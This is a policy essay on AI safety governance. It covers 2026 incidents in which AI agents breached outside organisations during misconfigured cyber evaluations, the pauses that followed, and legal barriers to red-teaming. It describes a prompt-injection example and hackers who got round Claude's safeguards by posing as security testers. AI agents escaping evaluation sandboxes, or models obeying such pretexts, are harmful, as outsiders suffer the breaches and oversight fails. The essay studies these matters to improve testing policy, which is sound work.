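Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer with a nearly finished model would have an even stronger reason to assume that the model is safe. An independent reviewer would need enough expertise to recognise a weak argument and the authority to stop the run.

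### When tests harmed outsiders

The strongest evidence for restraint comes from tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. These tests are safety research because developers run them to learn what a criminal could do with the models. In 2026, some of the tests went wrong and affected organisations that had not agreed to take part.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that in one case, harmful software from a model ran on 15 systems. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another security evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in that evaluation joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

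These evaluations were supposed to have a barrier like the final steaming in the steriliser example, but the barrier failed. Like the engineers at Chernobyl, the specialists who ran the evaluations had a good reason for the experiment, and some of the harm again fell on outsiders.

It isn't clear that the state laws would have prevented any of this. An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts as a critical safety incident in California only if, roughly speaking, the model also deceived its developer to escape control in a way that raised catastrophic risk. A developer could still have breached the framework clause, but only if it had promised in its framework to keep such tests isolated. This is a serious gap, because developers choose their own commitments.

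This suggests treating the way an evaluation measures dangerous abilities differently from the way it is isolated. Developers still disagree about how to measure these abilities, so a law that fixed the questions or the scoring would probably hold back useful research. Researchers have much less reason to experiment with whether a test can reach someone else's computers, so a rule requiring an independent check of the isolation before every hazardous evaluation would discourage few experiments worth running. The rule would need updating as models found new ways out, but so would a voluntary safeguard.

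Anthropic responded by halting its external cyber evaluations in July and later resumed them. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August. After another incident in September, it announced a wider pause on both training and evaluations with tools for its most capable models.

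The companies described these pauses as safety measures, and no statute required them. Anthropic halted work months after dropping its general pledge to pause, so in this case it showed restraint without that promise. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, just as independent testers' own legal worries may restrain them, but nothing published establishes this.

The pauses must have delayed some safety research, because a halted evaluation can't reveal a dangerous ability. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the delay. A useful estimate would cover how many evaluations each company postponed or cancelled, how long the delays lasted, and whether any model reached users before its postponed tests were complete. The delays may have done little harm to safety if the companies also postponed releases, but if they released models on schedule with fewer tests, the halt could have exposed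 the public to risks that the missing evaluations would have found.

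## Have legal penalties kept researchers from testing AI systems?

An engineer at an AI company can try a new test without asking any official. A university researcher who runs the same test through an ordinary account may breach her contract with the company, and in a few cases she could be committing a crime. The law clearly obstructs testing for child sexual abuse imagery, since producing it can be a crime even when the purpose is to improve a safeguard. For other tests, researchers have reported fears, warnings and lost accounts, but few have described abandoning a study.

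### Four routes to liability

The most common problem is a company's terms of service, which are a contract with the user. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) explains that companies' usage policies generally prohibit prompts that draw out undesirable responses, including some that the law allows. Red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, consists largely of writing such prompts, and anyone who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms of service. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him after he published his first results, and again when he opened new accounts to continue.

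Computer misuse law applies when a tester accesses data or systems without permission. Suppose a researcher suspects that an AI assistant will reveal a user's emails to her if she sends that user a message containing a hidden instruction. If she tries this on a real customer and it works, she may have committed a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. She can avoid most of the risk by running the test between two accounts of her own.

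In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake job-seeker accounts to find out whether recruitment sites' algorithms discriminate. A federal district court held that breaching the sites' terms would not in itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

American copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, found security holes in the copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs. He delayed publishing for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about this rule. During that time, people who had played the discs on their computers did not know about the danger. A researcher who had to break a lock to inspect an AI company's software could face a similar delay.

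Criminal law can also prohibit the output of a test. If a researcher tests an image model's safeguards by asking it for child sexual abuse material, and the safeguards fail, she has produced that material. Publishing a model may also be legally risky. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) examines when providers, including researchers who release a model, could be liable for abuse images that other people make with it.

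### Britain's authorised testers

AI-generated abuse images are illegal under British law. There is a defence for people who need to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove it, and a company testing its own product could not be sure of doing so. According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether an AI can produce abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who have not consented. Developers therefore cannot identify when their safeguards fail. The government was promoting a new measure when it wrote this, but it was also admitting that its own law obstructed safety research.

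On 12 November 2025 the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise testers. These testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds child abuse images and has them removed (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The bill already contained a narrower power to permit tests for abuse images. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new power would also cover adult material and advice on grooming children.

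Parliament passed the bill in April 2026. Under the Act, the Secretary of State can:

- attach conditions to a tester's authorisation, and change, suspend or withdraw it;
- charge fees to recover the cost of the scheme;
- make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to breach the conditions.

The government also promised to bring together experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect the testers' wellbeing.

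The testing provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, but they protect a tester only after both Houses of Parliament have approved regulations that create the defence and the Secretary of State has then authorised that tester. No such regulations appear to have been published yet.

The scheme resembles the experimental certificates that let pilots fly unproven aircraft within set limits. It should suit a large developer with lawyers and secure computers. A student who finds a flaw by accident would still be unprotected, because the defence covers only people who already have permission. And if an authorised tester thought of a safer way to store the images than her conditions allowed, she would have to get the conditions changed before using it or risk a fine.

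The government left the details out of the Act so that it could revise them quickly. It also rejected a requirement for Scottish ministers' consent, saying this could slow the scheme down, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). A single authorisation for the whole United Kingdom should at least spare testers the repeated reviews that delayed American hospital studies.

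The same Act could make some research riskier in the meantime. It makes possessing or adapting an AI model optimised to produce abuse images an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the testing power would let ministers permit relevant organisations to possess such models. Without that permission, a researcher who studied offenders' tools would have to rely on another defence, for preventing or investigating crime, and would again have to prove it.

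Even a good testing scheme would leave much of the problem unsolved. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that many abuse images come from openly available models whose training data included pictures of real abuse. A company that tests its own product can't fix a model that an offender runs at home. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Nobody knows how many of these images better testing would have prevented. The Act also permits testing but doesn't require it, and the foundation has called for a law requiring companies to make their models safer.

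### Less certainty in the United States

American testers have more trouble knowing which images are criminal. One federal provision, section 1466A, covers computer-generated images of children, but only if they are obscene. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, Congress added that limit after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in 2002. Obscenity is a standard in Kaplow's sense because a jury decides afterwards whether an image is obscene, so the tester has to guess the verdict. Other provisions cover images of identifiable real children, and a tester may not be able to tell whether a generated face belongs to a real child.

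Federal law has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. It might help someone who generates one by accident. But a systematic test could involve hundreds of prompts, and a researcher testing a poorly protected model would exceed the limit almost at once. The defence also covers only possession, not production.

Developers can test indirectly, for example by checking separately whether a model generates adult pornography and whether it generates ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. But this doesn't show whether the filter meant to block the combination works, which is what the developer most needs to know.

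Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, described the legal framework and its constitutional limits in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024). Later Stanford research recommended that Congress let companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. She repeated the proposal in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of real people and of two young girls. She argued that the law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, "which frightens companies from taking this kind of action" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*).

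The Grok scandal is weak evidence that legal penalties have kept researchers from testing AI systems. xAI could lawfully have used photographs of a consenting volunteer to check whether Grok would undress an adult. Other American developers work under the same criminal law. A better argument for a safe harbour is that, under current law, a careful company can't run the most informative test without risking a serious charge.

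In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim proposed the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which is meant to encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images and to limit the liability of those who follow official guidance. The bill could make models safer, but it would not clearly protect someone who prompts a finished model to see what it generates.

### Promises not to punish

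Computer security researchers faced similar problems for decades before May 2022, when the US Justice Department changed its policy and told federal prosecutors not to bring computer misuse charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must design their work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security, so someone who looks for a flaw to extort a system's owner gets no protection. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn sees the same pattern in AI and notes that the government acted on security research only after major Russian hacks.

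The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also doesn't clearly cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, because bias is not a security flaw.

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance to keep impostors out, and anyone suspended by mistake could appeal. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

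*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and a larger group of co-authors, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of conduct for testers, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, often works on several companies' models.

Campaigners also tried to change copyright law. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from the ban on bypassing technical locks, and in 2024 it considered one for research into bias and other harmful output from AI. Boucher, an independent researcher, wrote in support that the lack of a safe harbour had a "real chilling effect". The Office refused the exemption that October. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, such as their power to close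 accounts, rather than from the ban. It kept an older exemption for security research. If the Office was right, researchers would gain more from changes to companies' terms than to copyright law.

Some companies have changed their terms. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they give access to, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing customers' data. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard promise that any company can adopt for its own AI systems.

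OpenAI and Anthropic also pay selected researchers to find jailbreaks. These programmes give testers clear permission, but the company chooses the participants and topics, and sometimes requires confidentiality. They are less useful to a researcher who suspects a problem that the company hasn't thought of or would rather not publicise.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
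| UK testing defence, once regulations exist | Authorised tests for abuse images and related material | Testers without authorisation; breaches of a company's terms |
| Justice Department policy | Federal computer misuse charges over good-faith security research | State charges; lawsuits; tests for bias or harmful content |
| US copyright exemption | Bypassing locks to find security flaws | Research on bias and harmful output; account closures |
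| OpenAI's safe harbour | Legal action by OpenAI over security and academic safety research | Research whose status is unclear; action by anyone else |
| EU Code of Practice | Retaliation by signatories against evaluators they have accepted | Everyone else who tests the model |
| HackerOne's standard promise | Good-faith tests of systems owned by companies that adopt it | Tests of other companies' systems; criminal law |

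A developer that promises not to sue researchers can give up only its own rights. If a researcher breaks into another company's computers during a test, that company can still sue, and no company can permit a researcher to produce illegal images. Private safe harbours can therefore solve the problem of contracts, but solving the abuse-image problem requires legislation.

### What researchers have given up

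The best-documented case of an abandoned study involves a social network. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, was studying how Instagram's algorithm ranked posts, using data from about 1,500 volunteers who had installed a browser add-on. Facebook, which owned Instagram, told the group that the project breached its terms. AlgorithmWatch feared a lawsuit it could not afford and shut the project down. Facebook denied threatening to sue and objected that the add-on collected information about users who had not agreed to take part. That concern is legitimate, even if it was not the company's only motive.

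People who test generative AI mostly report obstacles that they overcame. Southen finished his study and published it with the scientist Gary Marcus in January 2024. That September, OpenAI warned some users that they could lose access if they kept trying to extract the hidden reasoning of its o1 model. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that rewarded people for finding flaws in AI, complained that the warning hindered his safety work. Boucher's submission to the Copyright Office described the chilling effect and also documented a problem he had investigated himself.

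Researchers have published hundreds of papers on jailbreaks, many describing conduct that companies' terms forbid, so the terms have evidently not stopped this kind of testing. This is probably because companies rarely act against academics, and Calfee and Craswell's theory predicts that people take little care when they expect to escape punishment. The threat of punishment should deter testing much more where the penalty is prison, as it is for abuse images, and among people who depend on their accounts for a living or have no university to defend them.

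Evidence from computer security suggests that legal threats may also discourage researchers from reporting the flaws they find. In a 2016 survey organised by a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60 per cent of security researchers said that the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. These researchers may still have been looking for flaws, but if they didn't tell the companies that could fix them, only attackers would benefit.

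It is also unclear how much a safe harbour helps. The number of publicly recorded software vulnerabilities has grown since the Justice Department's 2022 policy, but it was already growing before then. A survey could ask outside AI testers to describe the last test they dropped and why. This would reveal much more than general questions about fear, like those put to American pathogen researchers. Some testers would have dropped a study because they lacked money or computing power, which legal protection would not provide.

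### Why developers keep the penalties

Developers keep their penalties mainly because attackers can pretend to be researchers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers had got round Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing defences. A rule protecting every account holder who claimed to be testing safety would have covered these hackers too.

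A hypothetical example shows how hard it can be to tell genuine researchers from impostors. Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 accounts for trying to defeat safeguards, and 100 of them belong to genuine researchers. The company offers protection to anyone who passes a check, and 95 per cent of the researchers and 2 per cent of the others pass. It would protect 95 researchers and 198 impostors. If only 0.1 per cent of the others passed, it would protect about 10 impostors.

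How much harm someone could do by posing as a researcher depends on what the company promises researchers. If it promises only not to close their accounts, and keeps the model's safeguards on, an impostor would gain only more attempts to defeat them. Access to a model without safeguards is far more dangerous, so it makes sense for the company to give it only to people it has vetted individually.

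Longpre and colleagues suggested having universities vet researchers. This might achieve the lower error rate, but it would favour people who already have an institution's backing. Southen, who tested Midjourney as a working artist, might have had nobody to vouch for him.
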